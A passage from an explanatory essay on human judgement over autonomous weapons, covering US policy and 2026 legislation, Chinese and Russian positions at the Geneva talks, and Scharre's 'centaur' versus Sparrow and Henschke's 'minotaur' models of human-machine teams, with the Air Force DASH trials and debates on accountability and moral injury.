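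The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to complain that America's competitors neglect it. It doesn't tell the Pentagon to drop the standard, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep it either. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the order could signal a major change in policy. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks.

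The deadline was 3 September. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a new directive. This is weak evidence that the 2023 text is still in force, because the Pentagon also kept quiet about its targeting doctrine.

Congress has meanwhile been working on rules of its own in the annual defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Unlike the directive, it goes on to list what a system needs:

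- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it
- a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that restores manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The Senate text would also turn the directive's review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Much of the human-responsibility language came from Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and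 Oyer, 2026) reports that he wanted people to retain authority over lethal force. A separate provision by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton would make the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills.

In its draft, the Senate committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. In its shorter version, approved on 5 June, the House committee tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves most of the content to the department.

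Neither version had become law by early December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and that the main obstacle was the overall defence budget. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and any bill not passed before the old Congress ends in early January will lapse. Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon set a schedule for a new Autonomous Warfare Command in a memo of 3 December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

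| Measure | Effect on the human role | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Design must allow appropriate human judgement | Apparently in force, with a replacement overdue or unannounced |
| Targeting doctrine | Foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor | Approved in April, unpublished when Bloomberg reported it in June |
| Presidential memorandum | Orders a rewrite of the directive without specifying human judgement | In force since 5 June |
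| Senate provisions | Would make human judgement, records and a means of stopping the weapon legal duties | Committee text, not law |
| House provisions | Would tell the Pentagon to update the directive | Committee text, not law |

### China, Russia and the talks in Geneva

China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, can't be terminated, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend it at any time and its use complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

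China's definition of an unacceptable weapon covers almost nothing an army would want to buy, because no commander wants a weapon he can't turn off. Beijing can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons and keep developing everything else. China does place some limit on acceptable weapons by requiring that people be able to suspend them, which resembles NATO's principle of governability.

Russia takes a harder line in its working papers for the talks. It argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, opposes a new treaty or moratorium, and rejects "meaningful human control" as a political notion with no basis in law. It accepts that people should control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. These are statements to diplomats, and neither China nor Russia publishes an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 to compare them with.

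A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so in practice any state can block an agreement. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Since 2023 its task has been to draft elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether that instrument would be binding. By 2025 its draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the British, American and campaigners' wording without resolving the differences between them.

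In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement in which 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to begin. The United States, China and Russia did not join it. States can also act through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but its resolutions aren't binding. The United States supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but both it and Russia voted against the next one in 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and asked for a treaty by 2026, but no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The expert group's mandate ran up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026.

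### Applying the standards to the launcher

The standards would rule out two versions of the launcher case. In the first, a hurried colonel approves all forty contacts on the program's list in twenty minutes, without opening the images, and a crew fires a guided rocket at each. In the second, engineers have connected the detector to the launcher. The launcher fires at anything the detector scores above 0.85 in an area the colonel chose that morning, which includes the civilian depot.

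| Standard | Hurried colonel | Connected detector |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The design rule is intact, since he could have used his judgement, but he may have broken the duty of appropriate care | Permitted if it passed its tests and both senior reviews |
| Senate draft | Probably no breach if he could have stopped each strike | Breach if it lacks a means of stopping it or a record of its selections |
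| Meaningful human control | Breach, because he lacked the time and information to decide | Probable breach, because nobody weighed the harm to the depot |
| British policy | Unclear, since a person selected the targets, at least formally | Depends on whether setting an area and a threshold suits a place with civilians |
| NATO principles | Arguably a failure of judgement and care | Breach if nobody can trace its choices or switch it off |
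| Chinese paper | No breach of the ban on unacceptable weapons | The same, as long as someone can suspend it |
| Russian papers | No breach beyond existing law | The same, since each state chooses its form of control |

The law of armed conflict applies in every row. Either version might be an unlawful attack, whatever the policy on autonomy.

Meaningful human control is the only standard in the table that the hurried colonel clearly violates. That is its main advantage, but also why armed forces dislike it, since a strict reading could rule out C-RAM, whose operators have barely enough time to certify a target. The American standard's wording can cover both C-RAM and a cautious strike near a depot, but this flexibility makes breaches very hard to prove. A commander could make the standard testable by recording beforehand what level of judgement a mission needed and why, though the directive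 doesn't require this.

Another weakness of "ultimate human responsibility" is that it does not require a person to make the decisions in any useful sense. The hurried colonel meets the standard because he is plainly responsible for all forty strikes, and a court might convict him for them.

An outsider could seldom tell whether anyone had met these standards. A crater beside a depot looks the same whether an analyst spent four minutes on the image or a detector fired by itself. Unusually fast strikes might suggest automation, but a well-drilled crew could produce them too. An investigator would need the weapon's test results, the senior officials' approvals, the threshold in use that day and a log of how long the colonel spent on each target to establish a breach. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has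 disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through its reviews. The Senate's demand for records would help most, though an outsider would still need access to them from the Pentagon.

In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, about whether they followed six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. These findings depend on what officials told the auditors. Ten projects out of more than 300 are also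 too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February.

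## Teams in which people direct machines

Governments usually defend human judgement as a legal or moral safeguard. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argues that human judgement also makes weapons work better. He proposed "centaur warfighting" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research centre. The term, taken from the mythical half-human, half-horse creature, describes teams in which people direct machines. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, promoted the same idea inside the Pentagon.

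### Why a team should beat either partner

Scharre begins with strengths and weaknesses much like those in Fitts's list. Machines are faster, more precise and more reliable than people at the tasks their designers planned for. Outside those tasks they are brittle, meaning they fail abruptly and often badly. People are slower and less consistent, but they can notice when something doesn't make sense. A soldier given the coordinates of his own base as a target will probably question them, whereas a missile will fly to them.

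Scharre's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

Testing can't remove this weakness, because complex weapons meet situations that nobody thought to test. Even a very low failure rate can add up. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on a friendly aircraft each time it meets one, a million such encounters in a large war would mean about a hundred attacks on friendly aircraft.

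The damage a fault does depends on how soon someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. Crews were in the loop both times and failed to prevent the shots, but they stopped the batteries afterwards. Scharre argues that without a crew, a battery with the same fault might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. He compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

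Scharre concludes that humans versus automation is a "false choice" and that the best systems combine the two. This assumes that the person can tell when the machine is wrong and can act in time. The Patriot crews could not do that before the first shot. Their record is much better evidence for using people to keep a failure from repeating than for using them to prevent the first one. Scharre recognizes this difficulty and warns that without suitable training and a culture of active participation, a weapon would have a human in the loop "in name only".

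The premise that machines are brittle has also weakened. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) expected machines to keep their limits "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances came, and in the U.S. Army War College podcast episode *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023), he said that the progress of the previous two years had surprised him. Newer systems cope with far more variety than the ones he first had in mind, but a commander can't infer from this how they will cope with an enemy who is trying to fool them.

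### Three roles for the person

Scharre separates three things that an operator may do in an attack:

- As essential operator, the person does work without which the weapon can't hit its target.
- As moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether the target is worth the expected harm to civilians.
- As fail-safe, the person steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

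One American crew performed all three within a few seconds on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo. Two F-15E jets had orders to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that a crew member steers using a camera in its nose. The crew member launched at the coordinates he had been given, but couldn't see a radar. Twelve seconds from impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. He steered the missile into an empty field with three seconds left. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

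A person can fill some of these roles without filling the others. A satellite-guided bomb needs no steering, so the crew that drops it are no longer essential operators, but they can still be moral agents and fail-safes if they can see the target and call off the bomb in flight. In the launcher case, the colonel is the moral agent when he authorises the strike. If the rocket accepts no commands after launch, nobody can act as the fail-safe during the last two minutes, even if a family walks out of the depot.

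Scharre would let machines take over the essential operator's work wherever they do it better. He thinks the other two roles are much harder to automate. His model for dividing the roles between people and machines is C-RAM, the gun used against incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its software tracks the rounds and, more reliably than people could, marks off a "Do Not Engage Sector" around every friendly aircraft. But the gun does not fire until the operator has checked that the target is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) write in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that the system could engage without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise it.

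C-RAM is a good example of the human as fail-safe. A person must approve each engagement separately, so one error doesn't automatically lead to the next. It is a less useful example of the human as moral agent, since destroying a mortar round in mid-air over one's own base seldom raises a hard moral question. Approval also takes time, and a large salvo would overwhelm the operators, so by 2016 at least 30 countries had similar defences with modes that fire without approval.

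A person acting as a fail-safe also needs a working connection to the weapon. On a ship or base, the operator sits beside the system and can cut its power. An enemy may jam the link to a distant drone, so commanders must decide beforehand what the drone does when it loses contact. Scharre gives them three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that people have already approved and doesn't use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also shoot back in limited self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack new targets that it finds on its own. Scharre sees some value in limited self-defence but doubts that forces need fail-deadly drones, since a person in a nearby vehicle could often approve attacks over a short-range link.

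### The chess analogy

Scharre's main evidence that a team can beat either partner alone came from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In 1998 he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game, and played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov attributed this to the computers cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics.

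Organisers then opened "freestyle" tournaments to any mix of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were weaker players but better at running the programs and comparing their suggestions. Human-computer teams in that event also outplayed Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess.

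In 2016 Scharre still wrote that centaur teams, which pair a human with an AI, played better chess than either alone. He added in a footnote that a human with only 30 to 60 seconds per move adds nothing and may introduce errors, and that he expected this time limit to lengthen until people added nothing at any speed. Seven years later he said on the podcast that this had happened, and that in chess the human now "just gets in the way". He cited Kasparov's newer image of the human as a shepherd, who picks the right AI system for each job and leaves the work to it.

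It is hard to prove that people add nothing. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, someone who steers the analysis patiently might still find something the program would have missed. But the leading players now draw nearly all their games, so there is very little left to gain.

People may remain useful in military command for much longer than they did in chess, because a commander has patchy information and an enemy who may do something no one has recorded. A chess program, by contrast, has complete information about the board and the rules, and can practise against itself millions of times. Still, the history of chess undermines the general claim that a human-machine team beats either partner alone. Teams won as long as each partner caught mistakes that the other missed. Once the programs made hardly any mistakes that a person could recognise,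 human interventions did more harm than good.

### Experiments on people working with AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together across many tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

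The results behind the average follow a pattern much like the one in chess. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. When identifying birds in photographs, for example, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower the score. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. One plausible reason is that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

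Combining people with AI reduced performance on tasks that required a decision. The results were better on tasks that created something, such as a text or an image, although only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no reliable difference. Showing a colonel a confidence score of 0.87 for a launcher may therefore not improve the decision.

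The experiments covered systems that are now old, but better AI doesn't automatically make better teams. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who had only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access to GPT-4 made little use of its ability, perhaps because nobody had trained them to.

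None of this directly refutes Scharre. The experiments measured average accuracy and mostly treated all errors as equally bad. His fail-safe is meant to prevent rare disasters, and an armed force might accept slightly worse average results to have fewer of them. But the findings do mean that a team can't be assumed to be more accurate just because it combines people and machines.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

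The US Air Force has been running the most relevant military trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes how the trial put serving operators together with programmers from companies and the Air Force for two weeks to build software for fast-moving air battles. The second and third trials produced figures for speed and quality.

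| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | Later in 2025, with results reported in January 2026 |
| Task | Recommend responses to about 20 battle problems | Draft full courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and risk |
| Speed | Under 10 seconds, 16 times faster than people | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quality | On par with people | Best software 97 per cent viable, people 48 per cent |

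In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, according to the Department of Defense. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The programs ranked their solutions by the situation and the commander's intent, according to Collins (2026) in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. Six thousand solutions to twenty problems is 300 for each, and a commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for a single problem. In practice, therefore, the program's ranking determines which ones the commander sees.

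Accounts of errors are mixed. In one case during DASH 2, only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts two officers' accounts. One said the trial had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Major General Robert Claude, speaking at a conference a few days later, was more measured and still wanted a person to decide whether a recommendation was the right thing to do. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force group in charge of the trials, said his team saw no hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) in DASH 3. Breaking Defense (2026) called that a stark contrast to other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

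DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the military's account of DASH 3, compares the best software with typical human performance, which favours the software. Seven teams entered, and the average program may have scored well below 97 per cent. The Air Force ran the trials and announced the results itself, and no outside body appears to have checked them.

The main problem for the centaur argument, though, is that the figures compare software with people, not people using the software with the software alone. Taken at face value, 97 per cent against 48 per cent would even be a reason to keep people out of drafting plans.

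Whether officers should still review the plans depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the software drafts 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, and an officer reviews them all. She catches two of the three bad plans but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones, or about five, so she makes more mistakes than she corrects. Her review is still worthwhile if carrying out a bad plan does more than about two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is clearly true of a strike beside a civilian depot, since the staff can usually replace a rejected plan in a minute. When incoming missiles will land in 20 seconds, rejecting a good plan may be the worse mistake. The officer's two rates are invented, and the Air Force would need to measure the real ones.

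Later trials don't seem to have filled this gap. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that a follow-on experiment in May 2026 showed faster decisions and better teaming, though analysis was still under way in July. In the most recent DASH, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload, and quotes the laboratory's lead for the trial as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. However, a crew with a lower workload doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

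### Who answers for a machine's choice

People might belong in the team even if they made it no more accurate, because someone has to answer for the killing and a court can't try or punish a machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical danger is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their part in the decision. He opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's remark that a person who delegates responsibility still has it.

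This works well as an ethic for commanders but leaves a legal difficulty. Suppose the detector connected to the rocket launcher mistakes a crane lorry for a missile launcher, and a rocket kills the driver. The colonel set the threshold and the area. If he knew that the detector confused the two, or ignored clear warnings, a prosecutor has a case against him. If the detector had passed every test and nobody could have foreseen the mistake, a war crimes charge against him or the programmers would probably fail for lack of intent or recklessness. The state can still owe compensation, since it is responsible for what its forces do.

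Commanders cannot fully predict the choices of soldiers or autonomous weapons. A soldier who murders a civilian can stand trial, and his commander's liability is in addition to his own. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, there is no equivalent person to try. Requiring a person to approve each strike provides one, but only if the approver had a real chance to decide correctly and is not merely someone to blame.

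### Heller's case against the human

Kevin Jon Heller, an international law professor who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier. Heller (2023) uses psychological research on stereotyping, stress, exhaustion and overload to argue that real soldiers make bad decisions in combat and that training can't do much about it. In his view, machines have faults too, but engineers can correct them more easily, and a machine can rehearse far more situations than a soldier without needing sleep. He adds that machines don't feel the fear of death, which no exercise can realistically reproduce for soldiers.

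In his view, an armed force may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fighting only if the state shows that the weapon would follow the law of armed conflict at least as well as soldiers would there. He expects machines to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He asks what moral case there would be for choosing soldiers over machines that meet it, and so accepting more civilian deaths.

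Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that he is too optimistic about the technology and treats human beings as hopelessly flawed. They expect incomplete and inaccurate data to make such weapons brittle. They also object that a machine has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death. Marta Bo, another legal scholar, argues that test results won't predict performance in a new battle, and that nobody can properly compare machines with soldiers because figures on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking. She also considers the debate over humans versus machines a distraction, because most armies plan to use them together.

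Heller replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that poor data, bias and unrealistic testing affect soldiers as well. He also argues that the law does not always require human judgement, because most of its rules on whom soldiers may attack depend on things they can see, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands. He admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He thinks teams should keep people in the loop only when the machine is unreliable, because people also wrongly override good advice.

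Heller is right that anyone who rejects the comparison altogether has to explain why a civilian should prefer to be killed by human error. But his argument has two weak points. The visible signs he relies on help with distinction, but much less with proportionality, where the colonel has to weigh the people in the depot against the threat from the launcher. He also compares how often soldiers and machines break the law without considering whether their errors happen together. A thousand weapons running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day, while a frightened soldier makes only his own. Scharre's fail-safe is meant for that case, and machines that break the law less often than soldiers on average could still need one.

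Bo's complaint about missing figures is also a problem for Heller's rule that the state must prove its weapon does at least as well as soldiers. If nobody has reliable figures for soldiers, the state can't yet prove this for most kinds of fighting.

### Moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It often brings guilt, shame and a loss of trust or faith. Clinicians distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear. Scharre has suggested that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing.

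Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts this in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025). He argues that operators may become "morally enmeshed" with their machines and feel responsible for what the machines do, especially if one kills unlawfully. He draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who treated a person and a tool as one combined actor, and partly on reports about bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers in those teams named their robots, occasionally risked their lives to protect them, and held something like funerals for those that were destroyed.

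He also uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Most people would find it strange if the driver felt no worse than a bystander. Someone who launched an autonomous weapon that then killed a child might feel a similar guilt, which is different from affection for a robot that clears bombs. This seems the most convincing part of the case, because it relies on an ordinary human reaction rather than a theory about people merging with equipment.

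Alexander presents his argument as theoretical, and his data come from the crews of remotely piloted drones. One study he cites found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder and depression. Other studies found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Distance evidently doesn't protect people who watch their targets on a screen for hours. But those crews choose the target and fire the weapon themselves, so we can't tell from their experience how someone would feel about a choice made by software.

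Taking the decision away from operators could itself cause harm. Alexander cites Jai Galliott's suggestion that people may suffer moral injury when a system prevents them from making sure that a killing is just by their own standards. If so, the operators most at risk may be those who must approve every strike without time to judge any. An armed force could begin to test this by studying the operators of its existing automated defences over time, as researchers already do with drone crews. Alexander also wants chaplains and mental health staff to help make policy on these weapons before units receive them, and more ethics training for the people who will use them.

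## Teams in which machines direct people

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct people in many military teams, whereas in Scharre's centaur a person directs the machines. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, they predict that software will increasingly choose targets and set tasks, while people carry, load, drive and repair. They name this kind of team after the minotaur, the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body.

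### Why software might take the directing roles

Sparrow and Henschke's argument starts with what engineers have found hard to build. Early AI researchers expected chess and mathematics to be the difficult part, but computers came to handle both well, while robots still struggled with things a small child can do, such as climbing stairs or finding a cup in a cluttered room. Sparrow and Henschke add that AI research is advancing much faster than robotics.

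Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has hidden this gap, because the air is an easy place for a robot, with few obstacles and little need to pick anything up. On land, an army has to cross mud, snow and rubble, tow guns into place, load them and clear buildings. On a ship, someone has to load the weapons and service the engines. Meanwhile, software can already combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to find and rank targets, sometimes better than people can. Sparrow and Henschke accept that judging whether a target is lawful can be difficult, but point out that the setting sometimes makes it easy. For example, every enemy submarine in a particular engagement may be a lawful target.

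An army that wants to replace people will therefore find it easier to replace the officer who ranks the targets than the gunner who loads the shell. Sparrow and Henschke expect competition to push armies toward machine-led teams, because if such teams win battles, an army that leaves too many decisions to people will struggle to keep up.

The argument is weaker, however, for the parts of a commander's work other than ranking targets. Sparrow and Henschke describe an AI general as a long-term possibility. AI gets good at a game by playing it many times, so an AI general would need a simulation close enough to real war to learn from. Existing simulations don't represent weapons, units, terrain and local people accurately enough.

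### The argument from tempo

Another reason for armies to delegate is speed. Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that new technology would leave people too little time to decide, so armed forces might have little choice but to hand many decisions to machines.

The launcher case shows how this could happen. With software, the colonel has nine minutes to decide, because the launcher stays for twelve, the rocket needs two and the preparation takes one. If enemy crews learn to leave after four minutes, he has one minute. If they leave after three, he has none, and the headquarters must either let the software fire or let the launcher escape.

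This argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where doing nothing means being hit. In other cases a commander has more options than the argument implies. The colonel could move his rockets closer, or authorize the software in advance to fire at launchers on one stretch of open ground with no civilians. In the second case he would still set the limits, but he would no longer see each target.

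Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, also question whether a force gains its advantage from making faster decisions within a fight. They cite Ukraine's campaign against Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in which Ukrainian teams used data from each attack to change the hulls, payloads and software of their uncrewed boats before the next one. A small force kept the fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports because it adapted between engagements faster than the Russians did. Adapting between engagements doesn't help a crew with seconds to stop a missile, but the campaign suggests that an army can gain a lot from speed without giving software command of a battle.

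*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* cites US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is more than a mathematical computation, but warns that the search for fast, reliable options may still remove people from much of the process. Even an army that values human judgement may end up leaving no time for it.

### What became of the examples

Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is the Amazon warehouse. The company's software assigns goods to wherever they will be quickest to collect, so workers can't find anything without a handheld device that directs them. Lorry drivers increasingly work under similar software, which assigns their routes, monitors their speed and sometimes penalises them automatically.

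The warehouses still fit the description, but robots have started to take over the handling as well. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. Two months later the company said it had deployed its millionth robot. This suggests that the minotaur may be a temporary stage in some workplaces, until machines can do the physical work too. It doesn't show that robots will soon load guns on a battlefield, which is far less orderly than a warehouse.

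One military example is software that reportedly assigned targets to Ukrainian guns much as a taxi app assigns passengers to drivers. In May 2022 *The Times* credited it with helping to destroy a Russian battalion. Drones have since overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties in that war. Ukraine's government has also introduced a scheme in which units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on new drones. Officials can influence which targets crews pursue by changing how many points each type is worth. Because people set the priorities and a digital marketplace transmits them, the scheme doesn't fit either the centaur or the minotaur model very well. Ukrainian units also use ground robots to carry ammunition and evacuate wounded soldiers, two of the physical jobs that were expected to require humans.

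The headset has fared worst of these examples. The US Army planned to give infantry a mixed-reality headset, adapted from Microsoft's HoloLens, that would display tactical data. It also asked companies about adding AI to detect targets, make tactical predictions and serve as a "digital battlefield assistant". Soldiers who tested the headset in 2022 complained of headaches, nausea and eye strain. Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, an American defence company, in 2025. Later that year the Army was again paying for prototypes under a new name, and squads directed by a headset are still only a prediction.

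### How advice turns into orders

The Army's request described the AI as an assistant, but Sparrow and Henschke doubt that it would remain one, partly because of automation bias. Their argument also applies to a soldier without this bias, because the program may be right more often than he is.

Suppose a headset marks each figure in a window as a threat or not, and is right 95 per cent of the time. A soldier judging by eye is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree about 23 per cent of the figures, and the headset will be right in roughly five out of six of those cases. If the soldier always follows his own judgement, his mistakes will endanger the rest of the squad as well, so his sergeant has good reason to tell him to follow the headset. After someone dies because a soldier ignored it, the sergeant may start punishing people who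 do, which turns the headset's advice into an order even though no regulation has put the software in command.

These invented figures are averages, and the soldier may know something that makes the average irrelevant. If he has just heard a child's voice from that window and the headset has no microphone, he has a much better reason to overrule the program than a general feeling that it is wrong. A squad that forbids all overruling can't use what he heard. A better rule would let him overrule the program when he can name a specific fact it lacks, though he may not have time to explain it.

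In a recorded debate with Scharre for the U.S. Army War College, Sparrow warned against looking only for an acknowledged hierarchy. Software already ranks threats for people in air combat, and he thinks it will take a brave person to say the machine is wrong. Similarly, he and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, which Scharre treats as a model centaur, is actually a minotaur. Its operator has the authority to refuse a target but may hardly ever use it. Armed forces could help settle this by publishing how often operators refuse targets and how often those refusals are correct.

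### The ethical case for and against

Sparrow and Henschke warn about the minotaur, but they also think there are strong moral reasons to adopt it. Software that tracks every friendly unit could prevent soldiers from shooting at their own side, especially as battles speed up. Finding and ranking targets faster gives the enemy less time to fire, so fewer soldiers die. A state fighting for a just cause also has a moral reason to field the most effective force it can.

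All of this depends on the software working well, and the article gives no casualty figures to show that it does. Automation can also cause friendly-fire deaths, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

One objection to machines commanding people draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as tools. Human beings can choose their own purposes, and anyone who gives them orders should respect that, but it is hard to see how a machine could. An AI general might, for example, send infantry forward to clear the way for a more valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke distinguish this objection from the worry that a machine would waste lives. That worry is about the machine's competence, and good results could eventually settle it. The Kantian objection would remain even if the machine lost fewer soldiers than any human general.

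Another objection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person treats them well. On this view, laws are compatible with freedom when they result from deliberation that takes account of citizens' interests. Machines can't take part in that exchange of reasons, so their power over people may always be arbitrary. In an interview about *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow said that software can produce something that looks like a reason for an order but doesn't stand behind its words as a person does.

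Sparrow and Henschke think both objections have merit but also apply to human command. Officers send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, and sometimes can't justify an order in terms of the soldiers' own interests. Soldiers accept this when they enlist.

This reply works better for volunteers than for conscripts, who never agreed to serve. It also leaves out the limits on a human commander's power. A soldier can refuse a plainly unlawful order, and a court can try the officer who gave it. An army could keep these limits by requiring a named officer to approve each of the software's orders and take responsibility for it. If orders arrive too fast for any officer to consider them, command by software is no longer comparable to human command.

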